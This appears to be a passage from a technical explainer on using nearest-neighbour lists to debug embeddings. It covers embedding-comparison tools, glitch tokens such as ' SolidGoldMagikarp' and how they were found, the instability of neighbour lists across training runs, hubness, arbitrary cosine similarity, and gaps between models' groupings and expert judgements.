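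Another researcher, who worked on language models, brought 5,000 phrases from a collection of common-sense facts to compare Google's language model BERT with versions further trained on those facts. In the original BERT, the neighbours of colour words included "blue umbrella" and "yellow ribbon", and phrases containing "friend" formed a cluster that broke up after the extra training. The researcher found both examples by selecting clusters on the plot, and they confirmed an existing suspicion that the original model grouped phrases more by shared words than by meaning.

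One of the program's suggestions did lead the researcher to the 17 musical instruments. After the extra training, less common instruments such as "bagpipe" and "piccolo" had joined the group. The researcher looked up their earlier neighbours, called them "just kind of garbage", and then checked the corresponding facts in the original data. This is the clearest case in these sessions of the program leading someone to badly placed items they hadn't thought to look up.

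The third researcher compared UMAP settings on data about 4,900 wines. One suggested group was actually two, which lay side by side under one setting and separated under another. This finding was about the plots, not a learned embedding. All three researchers found the suggestions very useful, but Sivaraman and colleagues caution that none had used a similar tool before, so they had nothing to compare the tool with.

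### Finding groups that only one model makes

A newer method looks for groups that exist in one embedding and not in the other. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, replace each distance with a rank, so that an image's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the next at 2, and so on. For images *i* and *j*, with ranks *a* and *b* in the two embeddings, they compute

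$$g_{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{a-b}{\min(a,b)}\right)$$

where the constant γ controls how quickly the value levels off. If *j* falls from rank 1 to rank 101, the fraction is −100. If it falls from 500 to 600, the fraction is only −0.2. The method therefore gives weight to pairs that at least one model considers close. It then clusters the images so that each group contains pictures that only the first model places together, and shows a small grid from each.

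One experiment compared two stages of a small network that recognised handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, with 94 per cent accuracy at the earlier stage and 98 per cent at the later one. An older method, which summarised each stage separately, chose almost identical pictures for both. The new method picked out digits that the network had grouped together at the earlier stage and separated at the later one. These changes in grouping could well explain the four-point gain in accuracy, but the comparison doesn't prove that the earlier grouping caused the errors.

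### When almost every list differs

A ranking is most useful when most items agree and a few stand out. In the comparison of 1800–1810 with 1990–2000, the scores centred on 0.18, so a typical word kept about 15 of its 50 neighbours. The few words that scored above 0.5 were numbers. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't single out the items that matter most when many differ strongly, as in a comparison of chemical molecules.

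Low scores are common even when two models embed the same text. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten models on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 research papers. Within a discipline and five-year period, two models shared on average 30 per cent of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours, or about eight. That corresponds to a Jaccard score of about 0.18, the same as for English almost two centuries apart. The match is partly a coincidence, because the list lengths and collections differ, but a low score alone is still poor evidence of a change in meaning. Retraining alone can also reduce overlap somewhat. Scores comparing the 1950s with the 1990s centred on 0.40, which suggests that some of the difference over the longer period is real.

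Low scores are not good evidence of faulty data either. Treny Ortega set aside papers with suspicious records or possible duplicates. The share of neighbours in common for the remaining papers rose only from 30.6 per cent before the clean-up to 31.4 per cent after it. Before the clean-up, the two embeddings differed almost as much on papers with no known defect as on the rest.

A comparison is easier to interpret when only one thing differs between the embeddings. Switching models replaced 69 per cent of a paper's neighbours on average, while keeping the model and giving it only the title replaced 71 per cent. An engineer who changes both the model and the input text can't tell from the neighbour lists which change caused the difference.

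### Errors that both embeddings share

If two models learn from the same photographs, and most of the huskies in them are in snow, both models may place a wolf in snow among the huskies. The wolf's two lists of neighbours will then be nearly the same, and its score will be close to 1. The Embedding Comparator displays the items with the highest scores, so a user might find the wolf among them, but it would be mixed in with items that both models placed correctly.

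Comparison is better at exposing items that a model has barely learned than at exposing wrong labels or shortcuts. With little data to fix its position, a barely learned item may end up in different places in the two embeddings. The authors with few papers fit this pattern, and the rarer instruments may too. Wrong labels and shortcuts affect every model trained on the same data in the same way, so a comparison is more likely to miss them. Using a second model trained on different data reduces this risk, but it also produces more differences that have nothing to do with faults.

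### Which embedding is right

A low score doesn't show whether either list is wrong, or which one. When Boggust and colleagues compared an embedding of emoji based on their written descriptions with one based on their pixels, most emoji scored below 0.1. The baseball's neighbours were other sports in the description embedding and white, round objects in the pixel embedding. Each list was correct for the kind of similarity its embedding measured.

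*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) argues that comparing models can reveal which concepts one of them is missing. But if only one model groups certain images together, that grouping could be a mistake, such as a set of unrelated animals photographed against the same fence. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026), which compares embeddings used to screen test items, warns that higher agreement between two results doesn't establish that either is correct.

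A model can improve on a task while its neighbour lists get worse. The researcher who studied BERT also made a version whose vectors were rearranged by a transformation called a normalizing flow, and it did better than the original on the intended task. But when the researcher followed a suggestion to a group of phrases about outer space, the new version had replaced other space terms among their neighbours with less sensible ones. The researcher concluded that the gain came from something other than better clusters, and began to think about combining the two approaches. It might be reasonable to use the new version for that task but keep the original for a search for related phrases.

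## Finding tokens that a language model barely learned

Comparing two embeddings can expose items that a model barely learned. In early 2023, two researchers found such items in a single embedding while looking for something else. The items were tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which several language models couldn't repeat when asked. Fifteen months later, other researchers had a program that could search a model's whole vocabulary for such tokens.

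### Tokens and their vectors

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The language model then looks up each token's vector in a table. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Engineers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, the units computers use to store text. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. Many tokens begin with a space, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" does.

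### A search for typical tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding the odd tokens while building a method to search for the prompt most likely to make a language model produce a chosen word. A program can't change a word gradually, so theirs adjusted vectors instead, keeping them close to the vectors of real tokens. This approach relies on related tokens lying close together. They had observed this using k-means, a method that groups vectors around average positions called centroids.

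Many of the groups made sense. To see what each one was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to its centroid, the average position of the group's tokens. The tokens they found had no connection with the group or, apparently, with anything else. The same handful kept turning up over many runs, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely even belonged to the groups whose centroids they were closest to.

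Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the odd tokens were among the closest to the centre of the embedding, which is the average of all 50,257 vectors. This was true in the smallest GPT-2 model and in GPT-J, an independent model with the same vocabulary. Excluding placeholders, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth-closest token to GPT-J's centre. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that the odd tokens had the shortest vectors.

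### Asking models to repeat the strings

A web search explained little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about the strings. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it produced "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of the request and tried them on a GPT-3 model. The results included evasions, insults and unrelated words, and one output for " guiActiveUn" was "You are a banana."

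To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 into requests to repeat a string. A program compared the outputs with the requested strings and ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked ChatGPT to repeat the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens were mostly fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

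*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a follow-up post, compared 85 odd tokens with ordinary words and random strings of letters and digits. Each prompt showed three strings with their copies, then a fourth string for the model to copy.

| Model | Odd tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 21% | 82% | 89% |
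| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The last column helps to locate the fault. A random string probably never appeared in the model's training data, but the tokenizer splits it into short tokens that the model has learned well. An odd token has only one vector, so if that vector is poor, the model has no other representation of the token to use.

### Common in one text, rare in another

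Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively suggested that the tokens had played very little part in training, and later work supports this. Engineers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" were the names of Reddit users who counted upwards in a forum, one number per comment. Their names were frequent enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to become tokens, but the text used for training apparently contained few of those comments.

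Byte-pair encoding also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens. According to a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. The algorithm made the shorter token as a step towards the longer one and kept both, although the shorter string hardly ever occurs alone.

Models that share a vocabulary provide a good test of the explanation. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) confirmed 10 faulty tokens in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia, which were both trained on the same text used to build their vocabulary. OLMo, which uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, had more than 170.

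### Why the odd tokens lie near the centre

GPT-J has one table of vectors to represent the tokens it reads and another to help predict the next token. The first table starts as small random numbers. A token's vector in that table changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from weight decay, which many training programs use to shrink all the numbers slightly at each step. The vector of a token that never appears therefore stays near zero. The vectors of common tokens move away from zero in many directions, which largely cancel out when averaged, so the centre (the average of all the vectors) stays near zero too. The odd tokens closest to GPT-J's centre were about 0.06 from it, while the average token was 1.00 away.

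This also explains why they were closest to the centroids of unrelated groups. Suppose that the members of a large group all lie at distance *R* from the overall centre, and that the average cosine similarity between two members, measured from that centre, is *c*. The distances from the group's centroid are then approximately

$$\text{to the overall centre: } R\sqrt{c} \qquad\qquad \text{to a typical member: } R\sqrt{1-c}$$

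If *c* is less than 0.5, the overall centre is nearer to a group's centroid than a typical member of the group is. With *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the centre is 0.55 from the centroid and a typical member is 0.84 from it. An untrained token at the centre can therefore be the closest token to the centroid of, say, a group of city names. K-means still puts that token in a different group, because it is even closer to the centroid of the other untrained tokens.

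GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them, so training moves even the vectors of tokens that never occur. Each step lowers the scores of all the tokens that weren't the right prediction. A token that never occurs is never right, so training keeps pushing its vector in much the same direction as those of other unused tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, these vectors ended up about 1.53 from the centre, compared with an average of 3.39 for all tokens. In GPT-2 XL, they were among the farthest, at about 3.33 compared with an average of 1.84. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that different starting values might explain this difference, but didn't test the idea.

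### A score for every token

A program that looked only for tokens near the centre would therefore have failed on GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo based their score on how training affects unused tokens, so the score depends on the type of model. For models with separate tables, it is the length of the token's vector in the first table, and the shortest vectors are the most suspect. Rumbelow and Watkins had discarded this guess, but it suits 18 of the 24 models that Land and Bartolo list.

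For models with a single table, they first collect tokens that training almost certainly never used, such as placeholders and bytes that don't occur in valid text. They average those tokens' vectors to get a reference vector *u*, then compute each token's cosine distance from it:

$$s_i = 1-\frac{e_i\cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

where *eᵢ* is the vector of token *i*. A low score means that the vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

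The program then tests each of the most suspect 2 per cent of tokens with repetitive prompts that would normally make a model very likely to produce it. It confirms a fault if the token's probability stays below 1 per cent on all of them. It leaves out tokens that are only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. Here are the results for six models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed, as a share of vocabulary |
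|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo report that language models typically barely learn 0.1 to 1 per cent of their vocabulary. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one of these tokens in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, the model family in which it first attracted attention.

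OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the scores with how often each token occurred in it. They found a strong correlation, and not only for the rarest tokens. They also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo and confirmed 191 as faulty, of which 175 were among the 993 most suspect. Testing only those 993, or 2 per cent of the eligible tokens, would therefore have found 92 per cent of the faulty ones. More than one in six of those tests found a faulty token, compared with about one in 260 for tokens picked at random.

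The cut-off probably worked less well for Qwen1.5. Because 83 per cent of the tested tokens were faulty, the program almost certainly stopped before reaching all the faulty tokens, so the figure of 2,450 is best read as a minimum.

The score is also limited to finding tokens that the model barely learned, so it would miss a common word whose vector had ended up among the wrong neighbours. It also requires access to the model's weights. For closed models such as GPT-4, Land and Bartolo could only test strings that looked suspicious based on the vocabulary or on open models that shared it. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings.

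### Newer models

Vocabularies newer than GPT-2's also have this problem. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a search for such tokens in two Chinese models, which took about a day. The author asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each of 70,698 tokens twice, then sorted the failures by hand. Many were fragments, such as "CHANTABILITY", which the model expanded to "MERCHANTABILITY". Given "Nameeee", it produced arrows, emoji and other symbols. The author also estimated that about a hundred faulty tokens came from languages other than English, mostly languages of the Philippines.

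This search excluded 57,302 of the 128,000 tokens, many of them Chinese, because their raw form was hard to read. The prompts also put each string in quotation marks, which can change how the tokenizer splits it. A reader noticed that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is one token by itself but several in quotation marks, so the search never tested that token.

A low score isn't a reliable sign of trouble in every model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examined an open model that shares its vocabulary with GPT-5. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, as one would expect of unused tokens, but some of the longest vectors belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. Finke asked GPT-5 to translate the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors, four times each. Of the 49 in the published table, it got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Anthropic's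 Claude 4 translated them all correctly, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate. A program that tested only the shortest vectors would have missed these failures. One reader objected that many factors affect a vector's length, and that drawing firm conclusions from it would take controlled experiments.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent search, tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. It asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called the token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. In each model, 12 to 20 per cent of the vocabulary counted as glitches. On the repetition task alone, the models failed for 7 to 10 per cent of tokens.

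Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024. Tang and colleagues counted any output that didn't match the token exactly, whereas Land and Bartolo required the model to assign the token almost no probability under several prompts. Rumbelow and Watkins also had a few thousand suspect tokens after their first pass, and ended up with 133. Too little training on these tokens can't be the only cause of the newer failures, because the larger Llama 3.1 70B, with the same vocabulary, failed to repeat about 1,700 fewer tokens.

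Some of the failures would still matter to users. One model described an icon library correctly when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the name was the single token "fortawesome". Tang and colleagues replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, which fixed 85 per cent of the faulty tokens on average. The text and the model stayed the same, so this is some evidence that the fault lay in those tokens' vectors. But shorter tokens could also make spelling and counting easier when nothing is wrong with the original vector.

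Strange outputs can have causes other than faulty tokens. Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 among the models with faulty tokens and cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), but that post is about a prompt made of ordinary words, "see the below", followed by a dash and nothing else. Its author thinks the model was completing what looked like an unfinished message.

### How much was luck

Rumbelow and Watkins weren't looking for a fault, but finding one took less luck than that suggests. When they later listed the tokens closest to a few ordinary fragments by cosine similarity, the odd tokens filled the lists, and almost any other token gave a similar list. Anyone who read a few neighbour lists from these models would probably have seen the odd tokens, and GPT-2 had been public since 2019.

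People in a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), were discussing the most famous token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", and GPT-3 models' failure to repeat it by 2 February 2023. The first post appeared on 5 February, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*. The people in the thread may have found the token independently or heard about it from Rumbelow and Watkins, who had been working on the subject in January.

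The two were luckier in their choice of model, because the tokens nearest the centre in GPT-2 XL are "'re", " It" and " That", which are too ordinary to have prompted a web search.

Skill mattered more in the next steps. The researchers noticed that the same strings returned from run to run, proposed a testable explanation, replaced it when the data refuted it, and then tested how models behaved. McCormick (2025), who compares vectors from inside a language model with its vocabulary, filters out very rare tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp", which are often among the closest matches. That is sensible for someone who already knows about these tokens and is studying something else, but in 2022 the same filter would have hidden the discovery.

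How often reading neighbour lists in this way reveals a fault can't be known, because Rumbelow and Watkins don't report how many groups they made or how many centroids they looked up, and people who find nothing seldom publish that. Their success is also a poor guide to other searches, because untrained tokens appeared in the lists of almost everything else. Most faults, such as BERT's misplacement of "bagpipes", appear only in the lists of the affected items and their neighbours, so people are much less likely to find them by chance.

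## When neighbour lists mislead

Rumbelow and Watkins found tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" on the neighbour lists of ordinary word fragments. They learned almost nothing about the fragments from these lists, though they did learn something about the tokens. A list can also mislead because of random variation in training, the choice of closeness measure, or the way the reader interprets it.

### Training the same model again

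Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different vectors. That wouldn't matter for debugging if every item kept the same neighbours. In 2018, two groups tested whether neighbours stayed the same in the word embeddings then in common use.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, that two embeddings share. They trained word2vec, a popular method, three times on New York Times arts articles, with different random starting values. For "international", pairs of runs shared four of the ten neighbours on average, and only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists.

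They then measured 2,521 words across many embeddings. Average stability ranged from 22 per cent for punctuation marks to 47 per cent for numerals, with nouns at 30 per cent. These averages don't isolate the effect of retraining, because many comparisons were between different training methods or collections of text. A more useful finding for debugging is that common words weren't reliably stable. In a statistical model of stability, word frequency explained less than 1 per cent of the variation, while all the measured properties together explained 30 per cent. However, the study included only words that occurred in all seven collections, which would have excluded many of the rarest.

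Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, varied the training text as well. They used six collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, and four training methods. For each combination they trained 50 models in each of three settings:

- **Fixed.** Every run used the same documents in the same order.
- **Shuffled.** Every run used the same documents in a new random order.
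- **Bootstrap.** Every run drew documents at random until it had as many as the original collection. A document could come up more than once, so each run left out about 37 per cent of them.

Shuffling changed the similarities only slightly more than retraining did. Bootstrapping changed them more for all four methods, and for some words, two lists of ten neighbours had no words in common. The table shows the five nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in three bootstrap runs on opinions from one American appeals court.

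| Run | Nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" |
|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus |
| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin |

The lists for "evolution" in a collection of Reddit science questions were steadier. "Selection" came first in all seven printed runs, and three other words were on every list. The court collection contains more text in total, but its documents are far fewer and longer, averaging 2,108 words compared with 44 in the Reddit collection. Leaving out one long opinion can remove most uses of a word that is common in that case and rare elsewhere. The two examples also used different training methods, so document length may not fully explain the difference.

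An unstable neighbour list doesn't necessarily mean unstable behaviour. Wendlandt and colleagues gave word2vec vectors to a network that labels words by part of speech. The network labelled 85.0 per cent of words correctly when the vectors were fixed and 95.5 per cent when training could adjust them. Training generally moved the vectors of less stable words further. This seems to have made up for some of the instability, so a strange list from the original vectors could have pointed to a problem that the finished network no longer had.

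### What is known about current embeddings

There is less direct evidence for current models. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), developers retrained a text embedding model for African languages with three random seeds. The average score across 12 tasks stayed between 63.5 and 63.6, but they didn't compare neighbour lists. Two runs could score equally well while finding different neighbours of similar quality. Engineers who download a finished model may never notice the problem, because they see lists from only one training run, and those lists are the same every time they look.

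Testing a neighbour list by slightly changing the query takes less compute than retraining the model. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) found that, in models that search for images from a written description, slight changes to the description altered the ranking of results. The rankings generally changed more when the query's vector moved further, but some models were much more sensitive than others to a move of the same size.

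Models that work well can also disagree about neighbours, as Treny Ortega found with research papers. Several recent studies use captioned pictures to measure agreement between image models and language models. They find each picture's neighbours with an image model and its caption's neighbours with a language model, then count the pairs that appear on both lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some agreement about close neighbours remained after correcting for chance, but agreement about the overall arrangement mostly did not. Earlier work had found that more capable language models agreed better with image models, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this trend weakened greatly when the search covered a million pairs instead of 1,024.

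The meaning of an overlap figure depends on the size of the collection. With lists of ten neighbours, chance alone would give an overlap of about 1 per cent among 1,024 items and 0.001 per cent among a million. An overlap of 1 per cent among a million items is therefore a thousand times what chance would give, but it amounts to one shared neighbour for every ten pairs of lists compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* describes overlap at about this level as "partial coarse agreement, not convergence".

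### Items that appear on hundreds of lists

If each of *n* items has a list of *k* neighbours, the lists have *kn* entries in total, so an item appears on *k* lists on average. The number of appearances can vary greatly between items, and those that appear on far more lists than others are called hubs.

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 random points and listed the five nearest neighbours of each. In one version, they drew every coordinate from a normal distribution and measured Euclidean distance. In three dimensions, no point appeared on more than about a dozen lists. In 20 dimensions the maximum was about 50, and in 100 dimensions it was several hundred. The points were random, so the ones that appeared on many lists, called hubs, had no special meaning.

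Hubs arise because some points are closer to the centre of the data than others. In 100 dimensions, nearly all the points in this experiment are between 8.5 and 11.5 units from the centre. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, the distance between a query *q* units from the centre and another point *r* units from it is therefore usually close to

$$\sqrt{q^2+r^2}$$

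A smaller *r* brings a point closer to almost every query. For a query 10 units from the centre, the fifth-nearest neighbour is about 11.3 units away, so the list includes only points within that distance. The table gives approximate results for three points.

| Point's distance from the centre | Usual distance from the query | Number of lists, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 14.1 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 13.1 | 40 |
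| 7.5 | 12.5 | 300 |

All three are usually too far away to make the list, but the third is much more likely to make it by chance. In three dimensions, a central position gives no such advantage because most queries have several points much closer to them than the centre is.

Real data are usually less extreme than random points with the same number of coordinates, because the coordinates are related and the data effectively have fewer dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues still found uneven counts in most of the 50 real datasets they examined. Hubs there tended to be near the centres of clusters. Switching to cosine similarity removed the hubs from the normally distributed points, because it doesn't depend on a point's distance from the origin. But hubs can remain under cosine similarity, which was the measure used for the most uneven of the 50 datasets, a set of film reviews.

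Hubs also occur in current search systems. *HypRAG* (2026) tested several ways of turning a text passage into a single vector, using 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries with ten results each. With the worst method, about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 result places, and the other 97.45 per cent never appeared. At least 30 per cent would have been missing with any method, because there were fewer places than passages.

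A hub on a neighbour list is weak evidence about the item someone looked up. If "oxide" is on the lists of 800 unrelated words, its presence on the list for "Xbox" is little help in understanding "Xbox". The hub itself may be worth investigating, as the untrained tokens were, but some hubs are harmless. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) attributes the hubs among language models' predictions to common tokens that suit the context, and common words are often the right prediction.

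A program can print the number of lists each neighbour appears on, with almost no extra reading for the user. It can also report the share of antihubs, which *GICDM* (2026) defines as items that appear on no other item's list. Someone browsing from neighbour to neighbour will never reach an antihub, so a badly placed one could go unnoticed unless they look it up directly. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes two kinds of remedy for hubs. Centring methods reduce the advantage of a central position, and scaling methods adjust each item's similarity scores so that hubs rank lower.

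### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

For some models, training doesn't determine which items are neighbours. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommendation system. Let *X* be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording what each user has watched or bought. The model learns two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, so that

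$$X \approx XAB^\top$$

Each row of *XA* is a user's vector and each row of *B* is an item's vector. The model predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of their vectors.

Now double the first coordinate of every item and halve the first coordinate of every user. Every product stays the same, and so does every prediction. In general, *D* can be any table that rescales the coordinates separately:

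$$(XAD)(BD^{-1})^\top = XAB^\top$$

Training also includes a penalty on large values, to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. In one common version, the penalty depends only on the product *AB*ᵀ, so rescaling doesn't change it either. Training therefore doesn't determine the scaling, even though the angles between the item vectors depend on it.

Take three items, P, Q and R, and a user with the vector (3, 1). The second row of the table doubles the items' first coordinates and halves their second coordinates, while the third row halves the first and doubles the second. In both rows, the user's coordinates are scaled the opposite way.

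| P | Q | R | User | Cosine of P and Q | Cosine of P and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2) | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | (−0.5, 2) | (6, 0.5) | −0.88 | 0.88 |

The user's predicted interest in P, Q and R is 4, 2 and −2 in every row, but P's nearest neighbour is Q in the second row and R in the third. R's presence on P's list might therefore look like a fault when it is only the result of arbitrary scaling that doesn't affect any recommendation.

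Steck and colleagues also found that if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of *D* gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. Each item is then similar only to itself, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help, because rescaling changes the distances too. In the example, the distance from P to Q is 1 in the second row and 4 in the third. Steck and colleagues therefore blame the freedom to rescale rather than cosine similarity. Penalising the users' and items' vectors separately removes that freedom and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

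Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity, or comparing users by their predicted interest in every item instead of by their vectors. Many contrastively trained embeddings are already trained on cosine similarity, so this argument doesn't apply directly to them. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they proved the result only for linear models and illustrated it with simulated data.

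### Neighbours that people wouldn't choose

Even stable, well-defined neighbours may not match what people mean by similar. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosine similarity in BERT, an older language model, with human ratings. Cosine similarity underestimated how alike common words were, even after the researchers allowed for words with several meanings.

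When neighbours and labels disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *KG-Neighbor* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples from a set of 20,000 programming questions in 20 classes. In each example, the question's 15 neighbours all share one label, which differs from the question's own. The researchers used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge separately whether the question's text suited its own class and whether it suited the neighbours' class, without showing the model the neighbours.

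| Question | Its label | Label of all 15 neighbours | Classes the text suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reading java .properties file from bash" | bash | spring | bash only |
| "Trying to get rsync to copy files back to svn" | osx | svn | svn only |
| "DB backup problem with Spring/Hibernate" | spring | hibernate | both |
| "How come it is so expensive?" | ajax | magento | neither |

Each case calls for a different response, despite the vote of 15 to 0. The first question is probably in the wrong place, and the second probably has the wrong label. The third belongs in both classes, and the fourth is too vague to classify. Kim and colleagues caution that these judgements don't establish what caused the mismatch. They also slightly adjusted the original distances to bring together questions that state the same facts, then counted neighbours on a UMAP plot, which distorts distances. The votes might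 have been less lopsided in the full embedding.

*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with experts' groupings. Six people, five of them from a Danish political think tank, arranged 20 statements at a time about welfare or responsible AI on a canvas, placing similar ones close together. Each person did this 14 times. A second group of six doctoral students did a shorter version online with descriptions of how the American government uses AI.

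From each arrangement, the researchers worked out which of two statements was closer to a third. If two people agree on a share *P* of these comparisons, their agreement score is

$$\alpha = 2P-1$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers averaged this score over easier and harder comparisons, then calculated it between each of 32 embedding models and the experts. The best models fell short of the agreement between experts by 18.2 points on welfare, 26.9 on responsible AI and 16.1 on government uses of AI. Because of the factor of 2, these gaps are half as large when expressed as shares of comparisons. On responsible AI, two experts agreed on about 82 per cent of comparisons, while the best model agreed with an expert on about 69 per cent.

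One of the clearest disagreements was over a statement that central regulation left Danish municipalities too little freedom. The experts judged it closer to a complaint about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law than to one about social inequality, and the best model did the opposite. The experts knew that the Budget Law is a form of central regulation, whereas the model seems to have relied on the general topic. A programmer who didn't know this about the Budget Law might well find the model's neighbours sensible.

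A model can score well on a general test and still have such mismatches. The model that best matched the experts ranked only 14th on the Danish part of a widely used benchmark, though the two rankings were moderately similar overall.

The experts saw each statement among 19 others, which may have influenced where they put it, while a model gives it the same vector every time. To see how much this mattered, Rystrøm and colleagues combined all the experts' arrangements into a single map with one fixed position per statement. The map agreed with the experts better than any of the models did, by 13.5 to 29.9 points, so fixed positions can capture much more of the experts' judgement than the models did. But the researchers tested the map on the same arrangements they used to build it, which gave it an advantage. The panels were also small and deliberately specialised, and other experts might have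 grouped the statements differently.

### Finding reasons for a list

Neighbour lists are easy to over-interpret because people are good at explaining why words belong together. In a talk about the 2018 paper, Antoniak showed that the nearest neighbours of "marijuana" included "testing" and "steroid" in sports articles, "tobacco" and "caffeine" on Reddit, and "heroin" and "crack" in court opinions. Each list suggested a believable account of how the writers thought about the drug. Antoniak asked how anyone could be confident in "these stories we're telling ourselves" if retraining the model might change the lists.

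The "pregnancy" lists, which all come from the same court, show how far such an account can go wrong even when it rests on real evidence. Antoniak and Mimno point out that someone who saw only the first run might conclude that the judges associated pregnancy mainly with abortion and viability, while someone who saw only the fifth might conclude that they associated it with prisons and family visits.

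A list of ten words contains 45 pairs, so a reader looking for a connection will often find one. But the researchers who saw "decadent" and "oxide" beside "Xbox" in 2011 rejected the list at once. None of these studies measured how often people accept a meaningless list, though an engineer can test this with control lists.

### Four checks and their cost

Training a model several times shows which neighbours depend on chance. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over bootstrap samples, and found that about 20 were enough. A program can do the averaging, so a person still reads only one list per item. Because each sample requires its own training run, this check is practical for small word embeddings but usually impossible for a model that takes weeks to train.

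**Random control lists** test the reader as well as the embedding. For each item, a program shows the item's own neighbour list and another item's list in random order, and the reader picks the one that belongs to the item. A reader who guesses has just under a 5 per cent chance of getting at least 20 out of 30 right. The other item should be similar enough to make the choice difficult. If the item is "pregnancy", picking its list over that of "surgery" is more convincing than picking it over that of "baseball".

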